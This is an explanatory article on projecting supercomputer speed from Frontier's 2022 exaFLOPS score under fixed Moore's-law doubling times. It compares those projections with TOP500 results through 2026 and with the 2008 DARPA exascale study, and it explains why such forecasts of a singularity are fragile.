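# Extrapolating exaFLOPS computing under a fixed Moore's-law doubling time, and why such projections are fragile

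## Frontier, FLOPS and Moore's law

A simple way to forecast computer speed is to assume a fixed doubling time, start from a current machine's speed, and multiply by two for each doubling period in the years ahead. One starting point is Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee that in 2022 became the first machine with an official score above one exaFLOPS, or 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. After enough doublings the plotted curve looks vertical, and some writers take that shape as a sign of a coming technological singularity, a predicted period in which machine intelligence changes society beyond what anyone can foresee. Their conclusion assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that hardware is the only driver of progress.

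### Operations, rates and totals

FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The exponent sets the position of the point, which lets it "float", so one format can hold both the mass of an electron and the mass of a star. The usual prefixes are giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). Each step is a factor of 1,000, or just under ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024.

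FLOPS is a rate, like kilometres per hour. The total number of operations in a job, usually written FLOP without the final S, equals the rate multiplied by the running time. A one-exaFLOPS machine takes 1,000 seconds to perform 10^21 operations, while a one-zettaFLOPS machine would take one second. At its 2022 score, Frontier would perform about 9.5 × 10^22 operations in a day.

A machine's FLOPS figure also depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Simulations of supernovas or cancer cells need 64 bits, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world’s fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022), while machine learning can often manage with 32, 24 or 16. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits and less data movement, so the same chip can process more of them each second. On a mixed-precision test, which does much of its arithmetic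 with shorter numbers, Frontier reached about 6.88 exaFLOPS in 2022, more than six times its 64-bit score.

A supercomputer's theoretical peak speed is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each can complete per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second. Real programs run slower because units sit idle while they wait for data. Measured speed comes from timing an actual program, usually High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes roughly (2/3)n^3 operations, so the score is that count divided by the running time. The TOP500, a ranking published twice a year since 1993, orders machines by HPL score and covers only those whose operators submit a result.

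The gap between peak and measured speed varies between designs. Frontier reaches about 66 percent of its peak on HPL, while LineShine, a Chinese machine that joined the list in 2026, reaches about 80 percent, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). HPL is also a favourable test. The HPCG benchmark is closer to the many simulations that spend more time fetching data than calculating with it. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Frontier at 14.05 petaFLOPS on HPCG, about one percent of its HPL score.

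### Frontier

Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates Frontier for the US Department of Energy. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD processors at an estimated cost of $600 million. At its debut, Frontier had more than 9,400 nodes in 74 cabinets. Each node is in effect a separate computer with one general-purpose processor (CPU) and four graphics processors (GPUs), so the machine had more than 37,000 GPUs in total.

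Frontier ranked first on the June 2022 TOP500 list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) reports 1.102 exaFLOPS on HPL, a theoretical peak of 1.686 exaFLOPS, and a power draw of 21.1 megawatts. The HPL result works out to about 52 gigaFLOPS per watt.

Frontier was the first machine above one exaFLOPS on the official TOP500 list, but perhaps not the first in the world. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) pointed out that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale machines running, one of them for more than a year, but neither had entered the ranking.

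Frontier's score has risen about 23 percent since its debut, with the same generation of chips. The latest increase, from 1.206 to 1.353 exaFLOPS, came in November 2024, according to insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer hits new highs in third year of exascale* (2024) attributes part of that increase to some 400 added nodes that developers had used for testing software. Al Geist, Frontier's project director, credited them with about half of the improvement. Better mathematical libraries and more experienced operators also helped. Frontier also reached 11.4 exaFLOPS on the mixed-precision test. The June 2026 list still gives its score as 1.353 exaFLOPS, with a peak of 2.056 exaFLOPS and a power draw of 24.6 megawatts.

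### What Moore counted

Most forecasts of this kind take their doubling time from Moore's law, which began as a remark about the cost of electronics. In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits (chips that carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon). Adding components to a chip spread the cost of its packaging over more of them, but a chip with too many was likely to contain a defect and be scrapped. The cost per component was therefore lowest at an intermediate number. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at about 50 for the chips of the day, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to keep that pace for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

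The forecast proved largely accurate. Ten years later, Moore (1975) analyzed the causes of the growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Annual doubling since 1959 amounted to growth by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Little wasted space was left by then, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

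Moore also got the timing of that slowdown wrong. He had delayed it by five years in his forecast because Intel, which he had since co-founded, was developing a type of memory chip that he thought would sustain annual doubling for a while. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that those chips lost data when stray radiation struck them, and the slower pace began at once. The first well-known exponential in computing was the product of three separate trends, and its doubling time changed as soon as one of them ended.

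The two-year version of Moore's law survived. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. (Transistors are the tiny switches that make up most of a chip's components.) No law of physics requires that interval. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview with Scientific American, Moore said the law had partly become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew the pace they had to keep to stay competitive and spent what it took. He estimated the industry's research budget at $20 to $30 billion a year.

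Many people know a third doubling interval, 18 months, but Moore said in the same interview, "I never said 18 months." He told Engineer Live that the figure probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and that it described computing power. Transistor counts and computing power can grow at different rates because a chip's speed also depends on how fast its transistors switch and how well its design uses them. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) notes that the popular press grouped all of these measures under the name Moore's law.

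Neither version applies directly to a machine like Frontier. A supercomputer's speed is the number of its chips multiplied by each chip's sustained speed. Moore's law affects only the speed per chip, and only in part, while the number of chips depends on money and electricity. LUMI, a Finnish machine on the June 2022 list, has the same AMD processors and Hewlett Packard Enterprise design as Frontier. It scored 151.9 petaFLOPS on 2.9 megawatts, about a seventh of Frontier's speed for about a seventh of its power. The difference in speed comes almost entirely from size. A government that doubles its budget and power supply can therefore come close to doubling its score with no advance in chipmaking. If budgets stop growing, the speed of the top machine can grow more slowly than the speed of the chips.

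### How smaller transistors once made faster chips

Dennard scaling, a set of rules that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974, explains why smaller transistors made computers faster for about three decades. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and reduce its voltage by the same factor, the current through it also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/κ² as much power. It also takes up 1/κ² of the area, so κ² times as many fit on the same chip, and the chip as a whole draws the same power. Each transistor also switches κ times faster. With κ = 1.4, one generation of shrinking gives about twice as many transistors, running about 40 percent faster, with no increase in the chip's power. Moore had already written in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

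Between the Intel 386 of 1986 and the Pentium 4 of 2003, clock frequency and transistor count each rose 200-fold, and performance on a standard test rose 1,000-fold, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). Even then, performance rose far less than the 40,000-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. Beyond the 200-fold gain from the faster clock, having 200 times as many transistors improved performance only about fivefold.

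Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) identifies two things the scaling rules left out: leakage current, which flows even when a transistor is off, and threshold voltage, the minimum needed to switch it on. Neither shrinks in proportion to the transistor, so voltages stopped falling as they had, power per unit of area rose, and chips became too hot to run any faster. Clock frequencies stalled at around 4 gigahertz, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of the problem.

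Transistor counts kept doubling, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip so that more operations could run side by side. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a paper on climate modelling, sums up the change as "slower arithmetic, but more of it". Frontier's CPUs run at 2 gigahertz, below the 3 gigahertz that Intel's chips had reached years earlier, and its speed comes from nine million cores working at once. Parallel work helps only with problems that programmers can split into pieces, and every added core needs power.

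### The growth formula

Growth with a constant doubling time follows the formula

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here C₀ is the starting quantity, t is the elapsed time, T is the doubling time in the same units as t, and C(t) is the quantity after time t. The exponent t/T is the number of doublings.

Moore's own first forecast makes a good example. The most complex chip in his laboratory in 1965 had about 60 components. With T = 1 year and t = 10 years there are ten doublings, and 60 × 1,024 is 61,440, close to the 65,000 that he published. The other two intervals that go by the name of Moore's law give very different answers from the same start:

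| Doubling time T | Doublings in 10 years | Growth factor | Components after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 1,024 | 61,440 |
| 18 months | 6.7 | about 102 | about 6,100 |
| 24 months | 5 | 32 | 1,920 |

Because the doubling time T is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. Lengthening it from 18 to 24 months cuts the ten-year result to less than a third, and the gap widens each year after that.

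The formula can be rearranged to give the doubling time from two measurements, T = t / log₂(C(t)/C₀), where log₂(C(t)/C₀) is the number of doublings in time t. From 1986 to 2003, Intel's processors became 1,000 times faster, which is about ten doublings in 17 years, or one roughly every 20 months. Their transistor count grew 200-fold, doubling about every 27 months. Even in the best years of Dennard scaling, these chips took slightly longer to double in speed than the commonly quoted 18 months.

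The same arithmetic shows how much the choice of performance measure matters. Frontier's theoretical peak is 1.52 times its measured speed, which is 0.6 of a doubling, or about 14 months of growth if T is two years. Its mixed-precision score is 8.4 times its 64-bit score, which is just over three doublings, or about six years. A graph that began with a 64-bit HPL score and ended with a 16-bit peak would therefore overstate progress by several years.

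## Projecting Frontier forward, and the record from 2022 to 2026

A projection from Frontier has to use one measure of speed throughout. The HPL score is the obvious choice because the TOP500 ranks machines by it. Frontier's first score was 1.102 exaFLOPS in mid-2022. One zettaFLOPS is about 907 times as fast, so the top machine's speed must double about log₂ 907 ≈ 9.83 times to reach it. If each doubling takes T years, the projected date is 2022.5 + 9.83 × T.

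The same start gives a speed for any later year. The start of 2045, the year that the futurist Ray Kurzweil has named for the singularity, falls 22.5 years after Frontier's debut:

| Doubling time T | Date of one zettaFLOPS | Doublings by 2045 | Growth factor by 2045 | Speed in 2045 (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2032 | 22.5 | 5.9 million | about 7 × 10^24 |
| 18 months | 2037 | 15 | 32,768 | about 4 × 10^22 |
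| 24 months | 2042 | 11.25 | about 2,400 | about 3 × 10^21 |
| 48 months | 2061 | 5.6 | about 49 | about 5 × 10^19 |

The first three doubling times are all called Moore's law. The longest of them gives a machine of about 3 zettaFLOPS in 2045, and the shortest gives one about 2,400 times faster. In the 48-month row, the 2045 machine equals 49 Frontiers, and performance doesn't reach a zettaFLOPS until the 2060s.

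An error in the starting speed matters much less than an error in the doubling time T. If Frontier had scored 10 percent higher, every later value would also be 10 percent higher, and with a 24-month doubling time the projection would reach a zettaFLOPS about three months sooner. The effect of an error in T grows with time. If the true T is 10 percent longer than assumed, n expected doublings shrink to n/1.1, and the projected speed is too high by a factor of 2^(n − n/1.1). With an assumed T of 24 months, the projection is only 15 percent too high by late 2026, when n is 2.25, but is twice the true speed by 2045. With an assumed T of 12 months, it is about four times the true speed by 2045. Two forecasters whose doubling times differ by a tenth would barely disagree about 2026, so checking their forecasts that year would hardly help decide whose 2045 forecast to trust.

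### Why the curve looks vertical

On linear axes, an exponential curve always looks nearly flat at first and then seems to shoot upward near the right-hand edge. With a 24-month doubling time and a chart that ends in 2045, the curve stays within the bottom one percent of the chart's height until late 2031, reaches a tenth of the height only in 2038, and climbs the entire top half in the last two years.

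The position of that turn depends on where the chart ends. If the same projection runs to 2060, it ends at about 490 zettaFLOPS, roughly 180 times the 2045 value. The entire earlier curve, including its steep part, then fits within the bottom 0.6 percent of the new chart and looks flat. The curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height in 2053 instead of 2038, even though the projected speed for 2038 is the same in both charts.

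In the formula, moving forward by a years multiplies the speed by 2^(a/T), whatever the starting date. Later stretches of the curve therefore have the same shape as earlier ones, only at a larger scale, and no year is a turning point. With T = 2 years, the speed rises by 41 percent every year, whether the year is 2023 or 2059.

A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, removes the illusion. Taking logarithms of both sides of the growth formula gives

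log₂ C(t) = log₂ C₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. The line has no bend at any date. The speed is also finite at every date, however large it becomes. A curve that truly goes to infinity in a particular year needs doubling times that shrink toward zero, and a fixed T rules that out.

Future Timeline's *Supercomputers*, a web page from August 2021, makes this kind of projection with a chart that extends the TOP500 record to 2055. It gives 2036 as the most likely date for a zettaFLOPS machine and the early 2050s for a yottaFLOPS machine (10^24 operations a second). It suggests that the applications of a yottaFLOPS machine could open up "a whole new plateau of possibilities" belonging to the singularity that many futurists predict. Its examples include simulating millions of human brains together and a "super AI" with a supercomputer for its brain.

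Future Timeline's milestones, however, get further apart. ASCI Red, an American machine with Intel processors, passed one teraFLOPS in 1997, and IBM's Roadrunner reached one petaFLOPS 11 years later, in 2008. Frontier passed one exaFLOPS 14 years after Roadrunner. The forecast puts the zettaFLOPS another 14 years later and the yottaFLOPS roughly 16 years after that. Each step is a factor of 1,000, so the doubling time lengthens from about 13 months in the first interval to 17 in the next two and about 19 in the last. Future Timeline also acknowledges that growth has been slower since 2013. It therefore forecasts exponential growth that gradually slows, whereas a mathematical singularity would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

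The link to the singularity comes from imagined uses of the machine, and Future Timeline gives no reason why machine intelligence should change in kind at 10^24 operations a second. Even the more modest uses depend on real programs speeding up as much as the benchmark does. In one example, a simulation that took six months in 2021 would finish in 15 seconds on a yottaFLOPS machine. The arithmetic is right for a millionfold gain over an exaFLOPS machine, but a program that spends most of its time fetching data might gain far less.

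### The fastest machine since 2022

By November 2026 the projection from Frontier had nine further lists to face. Frontier held first place until El Capitan, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, overtook it in November 2024. El Capitan's score was 1.742 exaFLOPS in June 2025, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), and 1.809 that November, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025). LineShine replaced it in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOPS and kept first place in November, when TOP500 (2026) announced that none of the ten leading systems had changed. Counting successive lists as half a year apart, the scores compare with the projections as follows:

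| List | Fastest listed machine | HPL score (exaFLOPS) | Projected, T = 24 months | Projected, T = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| June 2024 | Frontier | 1.206 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| June 2025 | El Capitan | 1.742 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| November 2025 | El Capitan | 1.809 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

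After four and a half years the top score had doubled once, a doubling time of about 54 months. It was 42 percent of the projection for a 24-month doubling time and 25 percent of the projection for an 18-month one. Even the projection for a 48-month doubling time, 2.4 exaFLOPS, was slightly too high. If the score kept doubling every 54 months, the top machine would reach about 35 exaFLOPS in 2045 and one zettaFLOPS around 2067.

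A logarithmic axis removes the illusion that the curve turns vertical, but it also makes this forecast, which was wrong by more than a factor of two, look nearly right. On an axis from one exaFLOPS to one yottaFLOPS, the gap between 2.2 and 5.2 exaFLOPS takes up only about 6 percent of the height.

Future Timeline's date of mid-2036 for one zettaFLOPS is now much harder to meet. The top score would have to double about every 13 months from LineShine's level. The record last grew that fast before the slowdown of 2013. Japan's K computer, for example, reached 10 petaFLOPS in 2011, three years after Roadrunner reached one. Future Timeline also forecast that machines of tens of exaFLOPS would begin to appear late in this decade. For the first ten-exaFLOPS machine to arrive by the end of 2030, the top score would have to double about every 22 months.

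### How LineShine doubled Frontier's score

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. Unlike the other four exascale machines, it has no GPUs or other accelerators, only general-purpose processors designed in China. It has 45,360 LX2 processors with 304 cores each, for a total of 13,789,440 cores. Its peak speed of 2.736 exaFLOPS is the product of the number of cores, a clock speed of 1.55 gigahertz and 128 operations per core in each cycle. That clock speed is even lower than the 2 gigahertz of Frontier's CPUs.

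The design is unusual partly for political reasons. US export controls prevented the Shenzhen centre from using American GPUs, as 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* for the Chinese news site Guancha. China invested in its own processors and network instead.

TOP500 lists these figures for the five machines with at least one exaFLOPS on HPL. The last column divides the score by the power:

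| Machine | Country | HPL score (exaFLOPS) | Theoretical peak (exaFLOPS) | Power (megawatts) | GigaFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 42.2 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 15.8 | 63.3 |

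Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts at its debut and delivered about 52 gigaFLOPS per watt. LineShine is twice as fast but draws twice the power, so it delivers the same 52 gigaFLOPS per watt. The top score therefore doubled between 2022 and 2026 through greater power use, with no gain in efficiency. Among other machines, El Capitan delivers about 17 percent more per watt than Frontier did at its debut, and KAIROS, a small French machine that leads the TOP500's efficiency ranking, reaches 73 gigaFLOPS per watt. Both fall well short of a two-year doubling, which would have quadrupled Frontier's efficiency to more than 200 gigaFLOPS per watt by June 2026.

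LineShine's lead also depends on the test. El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak but came second on HPL because it achieves a smaller share of that peak. On the mixed-precision test in June 2026, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOPS, behind El Capitan's 16.7, Aurora's 11.6 and Frontier's 11.4. TOP500 connects this modest result with LineShine's lack of accelerators built for lower-precision arithmetic. The best mixed-precision score has grown faster than the best HPL score, rising from Frontier's 6.88 exaFLOPS in 2022 to El Capitan's 16.7 in 2026. It doubled about every 38 months, which is still much slower than in the projections.

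By contrast, progress has been slow on HPCG, the test dominated by fetching data. LineShine leads with 22.00 petaFLOPS. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the TOP500 in 2020, before Frontier, is still third with 16.00 petaFLOPS, almost three quarters of LineShine's speed.

### How much the start date matters

The top score changes only when someone finishes a larger machine or improves the current leader, so a doubling time calculated from two dates depends heavily on the dates. From June 2022 to June 2024, the only gains came from improvements to Frontier, which raised the top score by 9 percent, equivalent to a doubling time of about 15 years. From June 2024 to June 2026, El Capitan and then LineShine took the lead, and the score rose by 82 percent, equivalent to a doubling time of 28 months.

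Frontier's first score was 2.5 times Fugaku's 442 petaFLOPS, so a series that starts with Frontier starts just after a jump and tends to understate growth. Starting with Fugaku in November 2020 gives a fivefold rise in six years and a doubling time of 31 months. That is shorter than the 54 months measured from Frontier, but still longer than the doubling time in either common version of Moore's law.

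### Growth of the whole list

The sum of all 500 scores grows more steadily, since a new machine makes up only part of it and older machines remain on the list for years. The sum rose from 4.40 exaFLOPS in June 2022 to 19.57 in November 2026, the latter figure according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian trade report. That is growth by a factor of 4.45, or 2.15 doublings in four and a half years, which gives a doubling time of about 25 months. The top machine's doubling time over the same period was 54 months.

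The intermediate totals fit a two-year doubling well. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a blog post that collects TOP500 figures, gives a sum of 8.21 exaFLOPS in June 2024 and 14.99 in November 2025. The sum was 18.73 in June 2026. Doubling 4.40 every 24 months gives 8.8, 14.8 and 17.6 exaFLOPS on those dates, and 20.9 in November 2026. Each actual total was within 7 percent of the projection. The same rule, applied in 2022 to the fastest machine instead of the sum, would have been off by more than half.

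The two measures diverged because the combined speed of the machines below first place grew faster than the speed of the top machine. New money went into several very large machines instead of a single larger one. In June 2022, Frontier was the only listed machine to have reached one exaFLOPS, and it supplied a quarter of the list's total speed. LineShine, now in first place, supplies 11 percent, and the five exascale machines together supply 38 percent. The combined speed of everything below first place has doubled about every 23 months.

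Near the bottom of the list, growth has been much slower. The November 2020 list makes a useful starting point, because TOP500 (2020) gave both its sum and the score needed to enter it:

| Measure | November 2020 | November 2026 | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 0.442 exaFLOPS | 2.198 exaFLOPS | 5.0 | 31 months |
| Sum of all 500 | 2.43 exaFLOPS | 19.57 exaFLOPS | 8.1 | 24 months |
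| Machine in 500th place | 1.32 petaFLOPS | 2.857 petaFLOPS | 2.2 | 65 months |

The same benchmark, ranking and period thus give three doubling times, the longest nearly three times the shortest, so there is no single rate of supercomputing growth for a forecaster to use in the formula.

None of the three matches the list's earlier growth. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (November 2025) compared the ranking with its long-run trend. On that trend, the largest machine would have had a peak of about 8 exaFLOPS, but El Capitan had 2.8. The whole list would have been about twice as fast as it was, and a machine would have needed more than 10 petaFLOPS to appear on it. The Next Platform judged that returning to that trend would take "an enormous investment". The sum fits a two-year doubling well, but supercomputing once grew faster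 than that.

### The fewest new machines on record

The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, or 5.4 percent of the ranking, which TOP500 called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". A year earlier, The Next Platform had counted 45 new systems and already found that list weak. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaFLOPS, less than a third of Frontier's first score. The list's combined performance rose by only 4.4 percent in six months. At that rate it would take about eight years to double.

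A single poor list is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, though. The November 2020 edition also set a record for the fewest new entries, and TOP500 wrote of "a flattening performance growth curve". The sum had risen by 9 percent in six months, but six years later it was eight times as large. The half-year before November 2026 also followed an exceptionally strong one, in which the sum rose by 25 percent. The scores of LineShine and HPC7, a new machine of the Italian energy company Eni, equalled about three quarters of that increase. Over the full year from November 2025, the sum grew by 31 percent, a doubling time of about two and a half years.

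According to 翁, who cites the American trade publication Network World, the organisers attribute the lack of newcomers to growth moving to "AI factories" (data centres built to train and run AI models) and from capability systems to capacity systems. A capability system is built to run one enormous calculation as fast as possible, while a capacity system runs many smaller jobs. If buyers now want capacity, they have less reason to build a single machine that breaks the HPL record.

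Recent trade reporting supports the first half of this explanation. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) describes AI data centres as absorbing new hardware while traditional supercomputers get lower priority. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that the owners of private AI clusters regard running HPL as a distraction. Running it also brings a company little prestige, because HPL needs 64-bit arithmetic and AI chips devote most of their circuits to shorter numbers.

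CHIE-4, a machine the Japanese company SoftBank runs on Nvidia's B200 chips, scored 135.4 petaFLOPS on HPL in June 2026 and ranked 21st. On the mixed-precision test it ranked seventh with 3.3 exaFLOPS, 24.4 times its HPL score. The same ratio is 8.4 for Frontier and 3.6 for LineShine. As more chips like CHIE-4's go into service, HPL scores measure a smaller share of the arithmetic that new hardware can do.

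### Machines outside the ranking

Like AI companies, Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not submit systems to the TOP500, according to The Next Platform. When Future Timeline published its forecast in 2021, China had 188 machines on the list and the United States had 122. In November 2026 China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China was building exascale machines over those years, so the drop does not mean it lost nine tenths of its large computers. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part. LineShine joined the list as an exception in June 2026, and TOP500 reported no other big Chinese system that November.

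Unlisted machines could bias the measured growth in either direction. If an unlisted machine was faster than the top listed one in 2026, the true doubling time was shorter than 54 months. But the two Chinese exascale machines reportedly ran before Frontier's debut, and if either was faster than 1.102 exaFLOPS, the series should start from a higher figure, and growth since 2022 has been slower than the growth in official scores.

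The same uncertainty applies to AI clusters. The June 2025 list had no results for the clusters that xAI and OpenAI use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*. One of them might well beat LineShine on HPL if its owner ran the test.

To meet the 24-month projection, such a machine would have to reach 5.2 exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic. That would take about 100 megawatts at LineShine's efficiency and about 86 at El Capitan's, at least twice what LineShine draws. The 18-month projection requires 8.8 exaFLOPS, or between 145 and 170 megawatts at those efficiencies. A company or government could build a data centre of that size, but it would meet the projection mainly by buying more chips and electricity. Each further doubling of performance at the same efficiency would double the power bill again.

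## The 2008 plan for an exascale machine by 2015

In 2007, when no computer had reached one petaFLOPS, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked a group of engineers whether a thousandfold gain over petascale machines was possible by 2015. Frontier became the first exaFLOPS machine seven years after that target date.

### A thousandfold gain in half the time

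Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, led the group. Its members came from universities, government and companies such as Intel, IBM and Cray, and they met almost a dozen times in 2007. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprinted the group's 2008 report in full.

The 2015 date was a goal, not a projection from a trend. Engineers held their first workshop on petaFLOPS computing in 1994, and Roadrunner reached one petaFLOPS about 14 years later, in June 2008. DARPA wanted the next factor of 1,000 in roughly half the time. Reaching one exaFLOPS by the end of 2015 would have required about ten more doublings, or one every nine months.

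Growth had never been that fast for long. Kogge's group fitted a trend to the TOP500 lists since 1993 and found that the leading HPL score had grown by a factor of 1.97 a year, doubling about every 12 months, while the leading theoretical peak had grown by a factor of 1.89 a year. At those rates, a thousandfold gain takes 10 to 11 years. The group took 2010 as the nominal date of the first sustained petaFLOPS, so it projected the first exaFLOPS machine for 2020, if the old rates could continue.

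DARPA also limited the machine to 20 megawatts and 500 racks. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second draws one megawatt for every picojoule (10^-12 joules) it uses per operation. The power limit therefore allows 20 picojoules per operation, which has to cover the memory and the network as well as the arithmetic.

The group first projected forward two existing kinds of machine, one with standard commercial processors and one with the simpler, slower chips of IBM's Blue Gene. Within the power limit, some of these projections fell short of the goal by as much as a factor of 1,000. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, judged that gradual improvement would produce an exascale machine "at best 2020ish", and that the machine would have limited memory.

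### The aggressive strawman

The group then designed a machine from scratch, which it called the aggressive strawman. Engineers call a provisional design a "strawman" when they put it forward to find its faults. Bill Dally, then at Stanford University and later chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, worked out most of the design.

Dally assumed the chip technology expected for 2013 and ran it at an unusually low voltage. The energy of an operation falls with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.6 volts, along with other savings, cut the arithmetic from 29 to 10.6 picojoules per operation. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, and the clock speed fell from 2.8 to 1.5 gigahertz. The design made up for the slower clock with an enormous number of arithmetic units:

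| Level | Contents | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 arithmetic units and their nearest memory | 6 gigaFLOPS | 0.14 watts |
| Processor chip | 742 cores | 4.5 teraFLOPS | 214 watts |
| Node | 1 processor chip and 16 gigabytes of memory | 4.5 teraFLOPS | 230 watts |
| Rack | 384 nodes | 1.7 petaFLOPS | 116 kilowatts |
| Whole machine | 583 racks | 1 exaFLOPS | 67.7 megawatts |

The arithmetic accounted for only about 11 of the 67.7 megawatts. Adding the small memories that hold each core's instructions and current data raised the figure to 23 megawatts, already above the limit. Most of the rest went to moving data between chips and racks, to main memory, and to current that leaks through idle transistors. The group concluded that an exaFLOPS machine was possible at around 67 megawatts but not below 20.

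Even that machine would have been hard to use. It had 3.6 petabytes of memory, or 0.0036 bytes per FLOPS, while recent supercomputers had 0.14 to 0.3. The group estimated that HPL alone would need about 10 petabytes to run in a reasonable time. Programmers would have had to supply almost a billion operations per clock cycle, and the group expected some part of the machine to fail every 35 to 39 minutes.

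Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, called the 67-megawatt estimate overly optimistic because it assumed that most of the data a program needed would be close to the arithmetic units, which is seldom true of real programs. A later study put the power nearer 500 megawatts. Kogge wrote that an exaFLOPS machine within DARPA's limits would not arrive by 2015 and might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

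### Seven years late

Planners kept postponing the target date. In December 2009, participants in the workshop behind the U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* were working toward 2018. Al Geist of Oak Ridge recalled serious concern that year that exascale systems might not be possible at all. By 2014, seven years after DARPA's request, the target was 2020, five years later than originally planned. Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia wrote at the time that meeting it would take more than a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

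After Frontier's debut, Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, compared the machine with their old design. By their count, Frontier arrived seven years after the 2015 goal and four years after about 2018, the date they got by extrapolating the earlier TOP500 curve.

Their comparison also includes Summit, an IBM machine with Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in 2018. Summit delivered 14.7 gigaFLOPS per watt, almost the same as the strawman's estimated 14.9. Kogge and Dally calculated that a machine 6.7 times as large would have sustained about one exaFLOPS on about 67 megawatts. The technology of 2018 could therefore have roughly met the extrapolated date, if someone had paid for the machine and its electricity and if a much larger Summit had run as efficiently as the original.

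The Department of Energy got a far more efficient machine by waiting. Frontier's 52 gigaFLOPS per watt is about 19 picojoules per operation, just inside the budget of 20. Its power draw of 21.1 megawatts exceeded DARPA's limit by about 5 percent, but only because it scored 10 percent above one exaFLOPS. The power target that had looked out of reach in 2008 was achievable, though not by 2015.

### What improved and what lagged

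Frontier's HPL score was about 1,000 times Roadrunner's, but few of its other properties improved that much. Kogge and Dally compared the leading machines since 2008:

| Property | Change from 2008 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| HPL speed | rose about 1,000-fold |
| Energy per operation | fell more than 100-fold |
| Clock cycles per second, summed over all processing units | rose more than 14-fold |
| Clock speed of each processor | stayed roughly flat |
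| Memory capacity per FLOPS | fell more than 10-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per FLOPS | fell more than 3-fold |

A machine's speed is its power draw multiplied by the number of operations it performs per joule. The 1,000-fold increase in speed combined a more than 100-fold gain in efficiency with a somewhat less than 10-fold increase in power draw. Between 2022 and 2026, the top score doubled through extra power alone.

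The same factor of 1,000 is also the product of a 14-fold rise in total clock cycles and a rise of about 70-fold in operations per cycle. Clock speeds were flat, so the extra cycles came from more processing units. The rise in operations per cycle came mostly from GPUs, which apply a single instruction to many numbers at once.

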